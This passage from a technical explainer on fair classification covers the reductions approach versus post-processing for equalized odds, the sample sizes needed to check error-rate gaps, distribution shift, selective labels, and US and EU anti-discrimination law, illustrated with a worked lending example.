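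However, grid search can miss solutions that require a mixture of rules. With a slack of 0.05, the best mixture makes 363 errors, but grid search can return only the rule with 340 errors, which violates the constraint, or the rule with 375. In Agarwal et al.'s experiments, grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data.

The number of training runs in a grid search also grows quickly with the number of groups. For demographic parity, the grid has one dimension fewer than there are groups. Equalized odds needs twice that number because it restricts two rates. With ten values per dimension, equalized odds takes 100 training runs for two groups, 10,000 for three and a million for four. Exponentiated gradient avoids this growth because it adjusts all the multipliers together.

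### What the optimality claim assumes

Agarwal and colleagues describe their approach as "guaranteed to yield the most accurate fair classifier". The result is guaranteed to be the best only among mixtures of classifiers from the chosen family, with allowances for the tolerance, the cap and sampling error. The guarantee also assumes that every training run finds the classifier in that family with the lowest total cost.

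Practical learning algorithms rarely minimise weighted errors directly. The number of errors changes in jumps as a model's parameters change, which makes it hard to minimise, so most algorithms minimise a smoother *surrogate loss* instead. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used scikit-learn's logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees on weighted examples. Logistic regression minimises the logistic loss, which also penalises correct decisions made with little confidence, so the classifier with the lowest weighted logistic loss can make more weighted errors than another in the same family.

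Boubekraoui and colleagues account for this in their version of the guarantee. If each training run returns a classifier whose Lagrangian is within τ of the lowest possible value, the final distance from equilibrium increases by at most τ. A small shortfall therefore does little harm, but running the algorithm for longer doesn't remove it. The stopping rule also uses the same learning algorithm to estimate how much the learner could still gain. If that algorithm fails to find a better classifier, the estimate is too low and training may stop too early.

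With a sufficiently flexible model family and unlimited data, minimising the logistic loss would push each score to the correct side of zero, so the classifier would make the same decisions as one that minimised the weighted error. Using the logistic loss in place of the weighted error is riskier for simple models, such as a linear rule with a few inputs, which is also where post-processing is weakest.

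### Computational hardness

Woodworth and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this difficulty on all data. Even without fairness constraints, minimising the number of errors is intractable for almost any interesting family of rules. The usual solution is to minimise a convex surrogate instead, such as the hinge loss, which can be done efficiently for linear rules. But this solution no longer works when the rule must satisfy equalized odds.

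Their theorem compares an algorithm's output with the linear rule that has the lowest hinge loss among those whose decisions satisfy equalized odds. The algorithm succeeds if it finds any rule, linear or not, whose hinge loss is at most ε higher and whose TPR and FPR gaps are at most α. If ε and α are both below 1/8, every algorithm that succeeds takes exponential time in the worst case. The theorem assumes, as is common in complexity theory, that random K-XOR formulas (large random systems of parity conditions) are hard to refute.

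The proof starts with a population for which some linear rule has an error rate below 10%, but for which it is assumed hard to find any rule clearly better than a coin toss. This population is one of the two groups. The other group contains only two kinds of people, in proportions chosen so that a rule can have both a low loss and nearly equal error rates across groups only if it predicts well in the first group. An efficient algorithm for equalized odds would therefore find a rule with an error rate of at most about 46% on the original population, contradicting the assumption that such a rule is hard to find.

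This does not contradict the guarantee of Agarwal and colleagues, which assumes an ideal learning algorithm and counts how often the method calls it. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard on real credit data. Still, it means a developer can't assume the result is optimal just because the software reports convergence.

Woodworth and colleagues suggest a weaker criterion that avoids the problem, *equalized correlations*. With R for the score and σ for variances and covariances, it requires

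σ(R, A) × σ²(Y) = σ(R, Y) × σ(Y, A)

Under equalized correlations, the score may be correlated with the group only as far as each one's correlation with the label explains. For linear scores this is a single linear constraint, so training with a convex loss remains efficient. With squared loss, a developer can instead train an ordinary linear score and correct it afterwards, using only the score, the group and the label, and lose no accuracy compared with training under the constraint. However, equalized correlations generally permits unequal error rates. For linear scores it is equivalent to equalized odds when the features, group and label jointly follow a normal distribution, which is impossible with a yes-or-no label.

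### When surrogate losses give the right answer

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, ask when a surrogate leads to the right decisions in a related method. This method adds one fairness penalty with a fixed strength λ to the training loss, instead of adjusting multipliers in a game. It replaces both the error count and the gap between groups with smoother functions of the score.

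Surrogate losses for accuracy and fairness provably lead to the right decisions only if their slopes fit together at a score of zero, where the decision changes. Two losses that each work well alone can therefore give the wrong decisions together. Ordinary training already has conditions on the slopes of the accuracy loss, and the new requirement links those slopes to the slopes of the fairness loss. For demographic parity, the difference in slope between people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0 in the accuracy loss must equal the difference in slope between the two groups in the fairness loss. Equal opportunity has a similar condition with an additional term.

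Logistic regression with a linear fairness penalty meets the conditions. If training comes within s of the lowest possible surrogate objective, the true objective is within √(s/2) of its minimum. For example, a gap of 0.02 in the surrogate objective allows a gap of up to 0.1 in the true objective. The result covers demographic parity and assumes that the score can be any function of the features.

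Above a certain penalty strength, the model can lower its objective indefinitely by making its scores more extreme, so no best solution exists. In a simulation where this threshold was 1.18, performance was close to optimal below it and deteriorated sharply above it.

Song and colleagues also tested equal opportunity on 150,000 consumer credit records, comparing borrowers under 25 with older ones. Y = 1 means a serious delinquency within two years, so the TPR is the share of future delinquents the model identifies. They trained a support vector machine that weighted a missed delinquency four times as heavily as a false alarm. As the penalty increased from 0 to 0.9, the TPR gap fell from 0.1273 to 0.0015, while the weighted error barely changed, from 0.0401 to 0.0399. But at a penalty of 2, the gap was 0.489, almost four times as large as with no penalty.

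Only about 220 of the delinquent borrowers were under 25, and Song and colleagues chose the best penalty from the same results they reported, so a gap as small as 0.0015 may not recur with new borrowers. The increase at high penalties is a more robust result, and it matters because a developer who sees a remaining gap might well raise the penalty further.

The reductions approach avoids this particular failure because it converts its costs into positive weights, reversing labels where necessary. Each training run is then an ordinary weighted classification problem whose loss can't fall below zero. The approach still depends on the surrogate loss to choose a good classifier from the family.

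### Extensions to more classes, numbers and subgroups

The original method handles yes-or-no decisions and typically enforces one fairness criterion at a time. Boubekraoui and colleagues extend exponentiated gradient to any number of classes. Their constraints cover every possible prediction, so no class has to be treated as favourable. In each round, the method gives every example one weight per class and trains the learner to predict the class with the highest positive weight. It can also enforce demographic parity and equalized odds together, but the two criteria conflict when base rates differ, so this is useful only if the constraints allow some slack.

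They tested three versions, one for demographic parity, one for equalized odds and one for both, on seven multi-class data sets with logistic regression as the learning algorithm. For each data set and each of three fairness measures, they compared methods on the gap between groups and on the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance. In 90.5% of these cases, at least one version beat ordinary logistic regression on either the gap or the F1 score without doing worse on the other. The equalized odds version did best and was undominated in 18 cases, compared with 12 for the combined version and 11 for the demographic parity version.

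Predictive performance fell most on the crime and obesity data, which had the most classes. On three binary data sets, reducing the gaps below those of ordinary logistic regression always lowered predictive performance. The choice of criterion also mattered on these data sets, since enforcing demographic parity on the Adult census data made the gaps in error rates larger than with no constraint.

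The results also depended on the learning algorithm. With gradient-boosted trees, all three versions did better than a competing method that changes the training data, but with random forests the competing method did better. Boubekraoui and colleagues suggest that random forests respond in jumps when the weights change, so the adjustments from round to round act like noise.

Some lenders want a predicted number, such as a risk score, instead of a decision. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) adapts the reduction to this case under two criteria. The first, demographic parity, requires that the share of people with predictions above any given value be the same in every group. The paper divides the range of predictions into a grid and treats each grid value as a threshold, which turns the task into cost-sensitive classification again. The second, *bounded group loss*, caps the average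 prediction error in each group and requires only training with weighted examples. Unlike equal error rates, it never forces a developer to make predictions worse for one group to match another. If no model can meet the cap for some group, the developer knows that this group needs more data or better features.

Two papers in 2018 also extended an early version of the reductions paper. Kearns and co-authors handle the many subgroups formed by combinations of protected attributes, such as race, sex and age, and Alabi and co-authors allow more general objectives than the error rate.

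Fairlearn and AIF360 both include the original method. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the documentation of both packages and found no clear statement of which non-binary protected attributes the reductions can handle. A developer with more than two groups should check that theirs are supported before choosing between exponentiated gradient and grid search.

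## From the training set to new people

Both methods equalise error rates across groups of people whose outcomes the developer already knows. When a bank applies the resulting rule to new applicants, the groups' error rates will rarely be exactly equal, even if the applicants come from the same population as the training set.

### Chance differences and the smallest cell

Each TPR or FPR is an average over one *cell*, the people in a group who have the same label. The bank's sample has four cells: 600 repayers and 400 defaulters in group 1, and 200 repayers and 300 defaulters in group 2. Another 1,500 applicants would put different people in each cell, so the measured rates would change a little. For the gap between two TPRs, the standard error is

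√[TPR₁ × (1 − TPR₁) / n₁ + TPR₂ × (1 − TPR₂) / n₂]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of repayers in the two groups. For the bank's original classifier this is 0.038, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.2 runs from 0.125 to 0.275. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 repayers in group 2. Even with unlimited data on group 1, the standard error would fall only to 0.035.

Post-processing doesn't remove this uncertainty. The bank's equalized-odds rule gives both groups a TPR of exactly 0.6 in the sample, but the bank estimated the acceptance probabilities from the same 1,500 people. The standard error of the gap is about 0.036, so a gap of 0.07 among future applicants wouldn't be very surprising.

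Even a large data set can include very few people from one group with a given outcome. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, predicted complications after surgery at hospitals for US veterans. Their first test set had about 34,000 operations, roughly 2,600 of them on women. At the overall death rate, about 28 of those women would have died within 30 days, and the rate for women was lower. With Y = 1 for death, the 95% interval for the TPR gap between women and men ran from −0.225 to 0.215. The interval for the gap in 1 − FPR was much narrower, from 0.112 to 0.138, because nearly all the patients survived.

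Very small groups can also determine the result when a developer reports the largest gap between any two groups. In Narla's COMPAS test data, seven defendants were Asian and one was Native American. One model's largest gap in error rates was 1.000, but it fell to 0.296 when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records. This removed only these eight defendants out of 1,235.

Weighting each gap by the size of its cell would hide large gaps in small cells. If repayers in group 2 made up 1% of the population, a bank could refuse all of them and still report a weighted gap of no more than 0.01. Woodworth and colleagues therefore compare rates within cells, which also gives developers a reason to collect more data on small groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues' census experiment used a weighted limit, which was less strict for small groups.

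### How many examples a check requires

Woodworth and colleagues calculate how many new examples are enough to check a finished classifier. The developer measures the TPR gap and the FPR gap, and raises an alarm if the larger one exceeds α/2. Suppose the sample size n satisfies

n > 16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × p)

where p is the smallest cell's share of the population. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the developer raises an alarm if the true gap is α or more and raises none if it is zero. For true gaps in between, the result could go either way.

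To detect a gap of 0.1 with a 5% chance of failure when the smallest cell is 5% of the population, the developer needs 16 × 6.46 / (0.01 × 0.05), or about 207,000 examples.

This bound is conservative because it must hold for every population. In a sample of 207,000, the smallest cell would contain about 10,300 people. The standard error of the gap between two cells of that size is at most 0.007, so a gap of 0.1 would be at least 14 standard errors from zero. A less demanding rule puts the alarm threshold two standard errors from both zero and α. This requires at most 8/α² people in each of the two cells, or 8/(α² × p) examples in total.

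| Gap to detect | Smallest cell | Bound, 5% chance of failure | Standard-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.3% (the bank) | 78,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 207,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1,034,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 827,000 | 64,000 |

At this failure probability, the bound is always about 13 times the simpler figure. Both double when the smallest cell's share halves and quadruple when the gap to detect halves. The simpler rule considers only one gap at a time and uses a normal approximation, which is poor for very small cells. Even by this rule, the bank's 1,500 applicants are too few to detect a gap of 0.1 reliably.

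### Why training makes gaps look smaller

These calculations apply to a classifier that the developer chose before seeing the sample. Training under a constraint searches a family of classifiers for one with a small measured gap, and some classifiers have one only by luck.

Suppose a family contains 100 classifiers, all with a true TPR gap of 0.1, and the standard error of each measured gap is 0.04. Any one of them has about a 2% chance of showing a gap of 0.02 or less in the sample. If their sampling errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is almost 90%. A developer who picks that classifier will see a much larger gap among new applicants. This becomes more likely as the number of classifiers grows.

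Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on the COMPAS data with penalties for unequal acceptance rates between men and women. The gap in acceptance rates was larger on new data than on the training data, especially when there were few training examples. With some penalties, the difference between the two gaps was twice as large as with ordinary training. Drawing half of each training batch from each sex helped, cutting the gap on new data from 0.026 to 0.003 with one penalty and 2,500 training examples.

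For equalized odds, Laakom and colleagues derive a bound that depends on the smallest cell. If that cell contains m people, changing one record can change their measure of the gap by up to 2/(m + 2). That maximum is 0.01 for the bank, but would be 0.17 if the smallest cell had ten people.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the reductions approach carries over to new people if the sample is large enough. For most common families of classifiers, the mixture's excess error over the best mixture that meets the constraints shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The extra violation of each constraint shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of examples in that constraint's cell. Four times as many applicants would therefore halve both bounds. If all the new applicants came from group 1, the bound on the error rate would still improve, but the bound on the gap for group 2 would hardly change.

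To obtain this guarantee, the developer must allow some extra slack in training, because even a classifier with equal rates in the population will usually show a gap in the sample. For equalized odds, the extra slack is

K × (1/√m + 1/√M)

where M is the number of people in all groups with the same label. K grows with the complexity of the family, and with two groups and 95% confidence it is at least 3.8. The bank has 200 repayers in group 2 and 800 in total, so the extra slack would be at least 0.40. The original classifier misses the constraint by only 0.15, so with that much slack it would already pass. The bank would need at least 96,000 applicants to bring the extra slack down to 0.05. In their own experiments, Agarwal and colleagues simply tried slacks between 0.001 and 0.1.

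More data can also mean more computation. As the sample grows, the tolerance must fall and the cap on the multipliers must rise for the optimisation error to shrink as fast as the sampling error. The bound on the number of training rounds then grows with the square of the sample size.

### A second step on fresh data

The dependence on the complexity of the family is not just a weakness of the proofs. Woodworth and colleagues construct a case in which constrained training has at least an even chance of leaving a gap that grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family. They remove this dependence by splitting the data into two halves:

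1. On the first half, find the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose measured TPR and FPR gaps are below a small limit.
2. On the second half, post-process its decisions using four acceptance probabilities, again with a small limit on the gaps.

The second step chooses only four numbers, using examples that played no part in training, so luck has much less influence on the result. Leaving out constants and the chosen probability of failure, the guarantees compare as follows:

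| Method | Excess error rate | Gap beyond the permitted slack |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained training alone | √(complexity / n) | √(complexity / smallest cell) |
| Constrained training, then correction on fresh data | √(complexity / smallest cell) | √(1 / smallest cell) |

To bring the gap below α, the two-step procedure needs a number of examples proportional to 1/(α² × p), the same scaling as checking for an existing gap. Rare cells are still the limiting factor, because equalising a rate requires estimating it.

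The first step is still necessary for accuracy, because correcting an ordinary classifier can raise its error rate sharply, as it did in the lender's example. The correction adds little error when training has already made the gap small.

The exact procedure is impractical because its first step directly minimises the number of errors. A developer can approximate it by training with the reductions approach and then post-processing on held-out data. The bank could repeat the post-processing whenever it learns more outcomes, without retraining the classifier.

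### Fitting thresholds on held-out data

A developer who only post-processes a score also needs data the model was not trained on. If the model has memorised its training examples, its ROC curves on those examples are nearly perfect for every group. Thresholds that equalise error rates on the training data may then leave the rates far from equal for new people.

Fairlearn's documented examples fit the thresholds on the training data, and Narla did the same in the main runs of the eight-domain study. This worked badly for random forests, which correctly classified every training record in data on 395 mathematics students and 99.6% of the training records in a survey of medical care. Post-processing, which was meant to equalise acceptance rates, increased the gap from 0.235 to 0.363 for the students and from 0.089 to 0.253 for the survey.

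Narla then set aside a quarter of the training data and fitted the thresholds on that. The gap now fell from 0.235 to 0.007 for the students and from 0.086 to 0.037 for the survey. With logistic regression and gradient boosting, held-out thresholds reduced the gap less than training-data thresholds in all four comparisons. These models may have memorised less, so they had less to gain from held-out thresholds, which were fitted on fewer examples. Narla made the comparison only for demographic parity, but memorised scores distort TPRs and FPRs too.

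The safest design uses three separate sets of people: one to train the model, one to choose the thresholds and one to measure the remaining gap. If the bank split its sample equally among them, each set would have only about 67 repayers from group 2, and the standard error of their TPR would be 0.06. The bank might gain more by collecting further outcomes for that group than by refining its method.

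### When the population changes

A larger sample of the old population doesn't help if new applicants come from a different one.

Some changes in the population leave equal error rates intact. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case where base rates change by different amounts in different groups, but the feature distributions of repayers and of defaulters within each group do not change. They prove that a fixed rule then keeps its TPR and FPR in every group, so a rule that satisfied equalized odds before the change still does. In their simulations, the equalized-odds gap stayed at about 0.03 however much the base rates changed, while the gap in acceptance rates grew from almost zero to more than 0.2.

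Suppose the bank uses its equalized-odds rule, with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.2, and the base rate in group 2 falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The error rates stay equal, but the PPV in group 2 falls from 0.667 to 0.429. The rule is also no longer guaranteed to be optimal, because another rule with equal error rates may now make fewer mistakes. If the bank corrects its scores for the new base rates but keeps the old thresholds, each group moves to a different point on its ROC curve and the error rates may no longer be equal.

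Equalized odds can fail when the features of repayers or defaulters change. In a recession, people with strong files may lose their jobs and default. The defaulters' files then look better, and the bank's FPR rises. If the job losses are concentrated in one group, an FPR gap opens even though the bank hasn't changed its rule.

Real populations can change in several ways at once. Davis and colleagues followed their surgical models through 1.7 million operations over 11 years and found that performance gaps between groups changed over time. Recalibrating the models for the whole population narrowed the gaps in some cases and widened them in others. These models had no fairness constraints, so the study doesn't show how well post-processing or the reductions approach would hold up under such changes.

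If some gap remains between groups, a change in the mix of groups also changes the overall rate. The bank's original classifier has an overall TPR of 0.75 because a quarter of repayers are in group 2. If half were in group 2, the overall TPR would be 0.70. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) report a related effect for acceptance rates in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. They trained several methods, including the reductions approach, on Californian census data with a tight limit on the gap between racial groups. In 11 other states, the reductions model's overall acceptance rate tended to be lower where more residents were white.

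### When the bank sees outcomes only for accepted people

A real bank doesn't know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Without this number, it can't reliably set the acceptance probabilities in post-processing or the costs in the reductions approach, so both methods lose their guarantee of equal error rates among all applicants.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal opportunity gap is always zero when measured only among people with known outcomes. Everyone with a known outcome got a loan, so the measured TPR is 1 in every group, however many good borrowers the bank refused.

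Old data can also mislead a bank about a new rule. Suppose the bank has been lending to bands A and B and is now considering lending only to band A. Among the repayers it knows about, the new rule would accept 300 of 480 in group 1 and 80 of 120 in group 2, so the TPRs appear to be 0.625 and 0.667, slightly favouring group 2. Among all repayers, the TPRs are 0.5 and 0.4, which puts group 2 at a disadvantage.

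The bank could use a model to predict the missing outcomes, but prediction errors would affect the measured gap. Of the 320 applicants it refuses in group 2, 80 would repay. If the model predicts that only 40 would, the measured TPR is 120/160, or 0.75, instead of 0.6. If the predictions for group 1 are correct, the measured gap is 0.05 instead of 0.2.

Valdrighi and colleagues estimate such errors from past borrowers, giving more weight to those who resemble refused applicants. This works only if the bank has lent to some people like that, so their method encourages the bank to lend to a wider range of applicants. The bank can also get the missing data by accepting at random some applicants whom the model refuses. Its equalized-odds rule already does this for one in fifteen of those applicants in group 1, and the repayment rate of those accepted is an unbiased estimate of the rate for everyone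 the model refuses in that group. The rule does not do this in group 2, so the bank would have to add random acceptances there.

### When people respond to decisions

The bank's rule may also change how people behave. If applicants chose whether to become good borrowers as in Penn and Patty's model, where the incentive to comply is proportional to TPR − FPR, the bank's corrections would change their incentives:

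| Rule | TPR − FPR, group 1 | TPR − FPR, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Equalized odds | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Equal opportunity, from yes-or-no decisions | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Equal opportunity, from the score | 0.6 | 0.35 |

Equal opportunity gives good borrowers in group 2 a better chance of a loan, but it improves the chances of future defaulters even more. In this model, fewer people in group 2 would then choose to repay, and the base rates would move further apart. The error rates would stay equal if repayers and defaulters kept the same features, but, as with other changes in base rates, the bank's rule would no longer be guaranteed to make the fewest errors. If people instead learned to improve their files without becoming more likely to repay, the error rates could also become unequal.

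Refitting the rule each year might restore equal rates for that year's applicants, but Valdrighi and colleagues cite studies from 2018 and 2020 showing that fairness in every round of decisions does not guarantee fairness in the long run, because each round changes the population for the next. Their own method uses reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of decisions. In simulations based partly on real data, it came close to the fairness and performance of a system with access to every true label.

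## Using group membership and random draws at decision time

Post-processing applies a different rule to each group, so the bank has to know every new applicant's group before it can decide. The reductions approach needs the group only during training, to set the costs. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a main advantage, because the group may be unknown at decision time. A lender that knows the group and may lawfully use it can still include it among the features, as the bank did in the worked run.

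### What the bank loses without the group

If the bank wants equal TPRs but knows only each applicant's score band, it must give everyone in a band the same chance of a loan.

| Band | Repay / default, both groups | Share of group 1's repayers | Share of group 2's repayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 380 / 70 | 50% | 40% |
| B | 220 / 70 | 30% | 20% |
| C | 160 / 235 | 20% | 20% |
| D | 40 / 325 | 0% | 20% |

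Accepting bands A and B gives TPRs of 0.8 and 0.6 for groups 1 and 2. Adding band C raises both by 0.2, so the gap stays the same. Only band D contains a larger share of group 2's repayers than of group 1's. The most accurate rule with equal TPRs therefore accepts bands A, B and D and refuses band C. It makes 625 errors (41.7%), compared with 375 when the bank can set a threshold for each group.

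This rule lends to people in band D, 11% of whom repay, and refuses people in band C, 41% of whom would repay. It does so because a very low score is the only sign the bank has left that someone belongs to group 2.

### Inferring the group from other features

Real files usually contain better clues to an applicant's group. Suppose they include a postcode that correctly indicates the group for 90% of applicants, whatever their score or chance of repaying. The bank can accept band C in postcodes typical of group 2 and refuse it elsewhere. The TPRs are then 0.82 and 0.78, and the bank makes about 376 errors, almost the same number as with group thresholds.

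However, the bank now uses postcode to decide who gets a loan in band C, although postcode does not help predict repayment once the bank knows an applicant's score and group. The bank refuses about 12 applicants from group 2 because they live outside the areas where most of group 2 lives, and accepts 28 from group 1 because they live in those areas.

Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) make this argument in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* In their hiring example, past employers chose people by work experience, and the women have less of it on average. A classifier trained to hire men and women at similar rates without data on their sex uses hair length, which has no bearing on the job. It rejects some short-haired women whom an ordinary classifier would have hired, and hires some long-haired men whom the ordinary classifier would have rejected. The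 paper also shows that separate thresholds for each group give the best trade-off between accuracy and equal acceptance rates.

Withholding group membership from the decision rule is therefore fairer only in that two people with identical files get the same treatment. Within each group, it can favour or penalise people who resemble the other group, for reasons unrelated to repayment, whereas group thresholds keep applicants within a group in order of their scores. Withholding membership also has the advantage that applicants need not disclose it and gain nothing by misstating it.

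### Wrong and missing records

Both methods use recorded group membership, which may be wrong. Suppose the bank records the wrong group for a random 10% of applicants. The TPRs of its original classifier then appear to be 0.793 and 0.65, a gap of 0.143 instead of the true 0.2. If the bank post-processes for equalized odds with these records, the recorded groups have equal rates, but the true groups have TPRs of 0.67 and 0.59, a gap of 0.08. If the bank fitted the rule with the faulty records but knew every new applicant's true group, the gap would be 0.055.

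*Equalized Odds Postprocessing under Imperfect Group Information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2020) shows that the correction still reduces the gap if mistakes in the records are not too frequent and, among people with the same true group and label, are unrelated to the classifier's decision. In the paper's experiments, the mistakes usually did not raise the corrected classifier's error rate under these conditions.

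If the second condition fails, the records can hide a gap completely. Suppose the bank wrongly records 40 of the 80 good borrowers it refuses in group 2 as members of group 1, and records everyone else correctly. The recorded TPRs are then 480/640 and 120/160, which are both 0.75, so the bank changes nothing although the true gap is 0.2. The reductions approach would fail in the same way, since it calculates its costs from the same records. This is a risk for a lender that guesses group membership from names and addresses, because the features that make someone's group hard to guess may also affect their score.

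Post-processing has no acceptance probability for an applicant whose group is not recorded. The bank could treat "not recorded" as a third group. That would match the group's average error rates to those of the other groups, but the rates could still differ between the true groups within it. A classifier from the reductions approach can decide on these applicants as usual, but it may also leave a gap because the training constraints did not cover them.

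### United States law

American lawyers distinguish *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, a neutral practice that disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification. Setting a different threshold for each group raises the issue of disparate treatment, while a single threshold that produces unequal outcomes raises the issue of disparate impact.

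In credit, the main federal rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* forbids lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. A separate threshold for black applicants or for women conflicts with the plain words of this rule.

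Age is a partial exception, because a lender may favour applicants aged 62 or older and so could lower their threshold to achieve equal opportunity. But a credit scoring system that takes age into account must treat these applicants at least as well as younger ones. If older applicants had the better ROC curve, equalized odds would require refusing some of them at random, which would break that rule.

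The reductions approach doesn't need an applicant's race at decision time, but it does need race in the training data, which a lender may not have. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, lenders generally may not ask about an applicant's race or sex. The exceptions include monitoring data on mortgages and some small-business loans, and voluntary answers for a lender's self-test of its own compliance. A lender may not use answers collected only for a self-test to evaluate creditworthiness. The advantage Agarwal and colleagues claim is therefore of limited use to a credit card company, which may not know applicants' groups during training or at decision time.

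It is less clear whether a lender that does hold such data may use it to set training costs. Regulation B treats a neutral criterion as unlawful if it acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A model trained to raise one racial group's TPR by relying on postcodes might fit this description. A lender could answer that every applicant faces the same model and that race plays no part in the decision. The provision does not mention training costs, so both positions are interpretations of a general rule.

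Regulation B had recognised an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977, but the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed it. The agency reasons that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and does not mention effects. It also fears that liability for effects would lead lenders to consider those characteristics when designing their policies. The change took effect on 21 July, and Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

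The regulation is now clear, but the meaning of the Act is still disputed. The CFPB acknowledges that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community lenders and developers challenged the change in federal court. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

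Disparate-impact claims also survive under other laws. The Supreme Court recognised them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage lenders still face them. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the change should matter most for credit cards, car loans and other lending outside that Act, and state laws are unaffected. Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026) reports that the Association has asked a federal court to strike down that state's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

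Employment law restricts group thresholds more tightly but gives disparate-impact claims a firmer basis. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act also codified disparate-impact claims, which the Supreme Court had recognised in 1971. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, which reduces enforcement by agencies. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own claims.

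*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives some support to employers who use the reductions approach. The Supreme Court held that a city could not discard the results of a promotion exam because too few minority candidates had passed, unless it had strong evidence that using the results would make it liable. But the Court accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Constrained training looks more like designing a test than changing its results, although the Court was not considering algorithms.

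Some scholars read the law more permissively. Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), argues that using race within an algorithm is sometimes not disparate treatment, for example when race only determines which other information the algorithm uses. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), argues that many race-conscious steps in building a model are not preferences that need special justification. Neither reading is settled law, and both predate the 2026 changes to Regulation B.

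Even where disparate-impact law applies, equal error rates are not its usual test. Agarwal and colleagues point to the "four-fifths rule" in federal employment guidelines, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. If the bank's applicants were job candidates, the original decisions would fail this test, with selection rates of 56% and 36%, and the equalized-odds rule would narrowly pass, with rates of 44% and 36%.

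### European Union law

Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for credit scoring and recruitment, to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, broadened this permission in a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

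The conditions remain strict. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an organisation may process the data only if:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- it limits re-use and applies strong security measures, including pseudonymisation;
- it controls and documents access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
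- it records why the processing was strictly necessary.

For systems that are not high-risk, and for organisations that only use a high-risk system, the possible bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The extension allows but does not require these organisations to look for bias.

The deletion rule suits the reductions approach better than post-processing. With the reductions approach, a bank could train a model with ethnic origin in the data, check the result and then delete the records. Post-processing requires the ethnic origin of each new applicant for as long as the bank uses the method. The bank might argue that each decision is a new correction, but it would have to explain why a method that doesn't need the data at decision time would not work. Article 4a does not settle this point.

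The permission in Article 4a covers only what data protection law calls special categories, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them, so a bank that compares men and women needs only an ordinary legal basis for processing the data. Article 4a also does not authorise different thresholds for different groups. The EU's equality directives prohibit treating someone less favourably because of ethnic origin in areas such as employment and services. They also cover indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, so a European bank can be liable for a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without justification.

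### What randomising adds to accuracy

Both methods may give different answers to two applicants with the same file and group. Without a fairness constraint, a developer has no reason to allow this, because accepting everyone whose probability of repaying exceeds one half is at least as accurate as any randomised rule. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) shows that under a fairness constraint, a randomised rule can be more accurate than any deterministic one.

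They give an example for demographic parity that can be restated with 800 loan applicants in two groups of 400. Everyone in the first group has the same file, and 300 of them would repay. In the second group, 200 people have a good file, of whom 100 would repay, and 200 have a bad file, of whom none would. A deterministic rule must accept all or none of the first group, so it can equalise acceptance rates only by accepting everyone or refusing everyone. The bank makes 400 errors either way. If it instead accepts a random half of the first group and everyone with a good file in the second, both acceptance rates are 50% and it can expect 300 errors.

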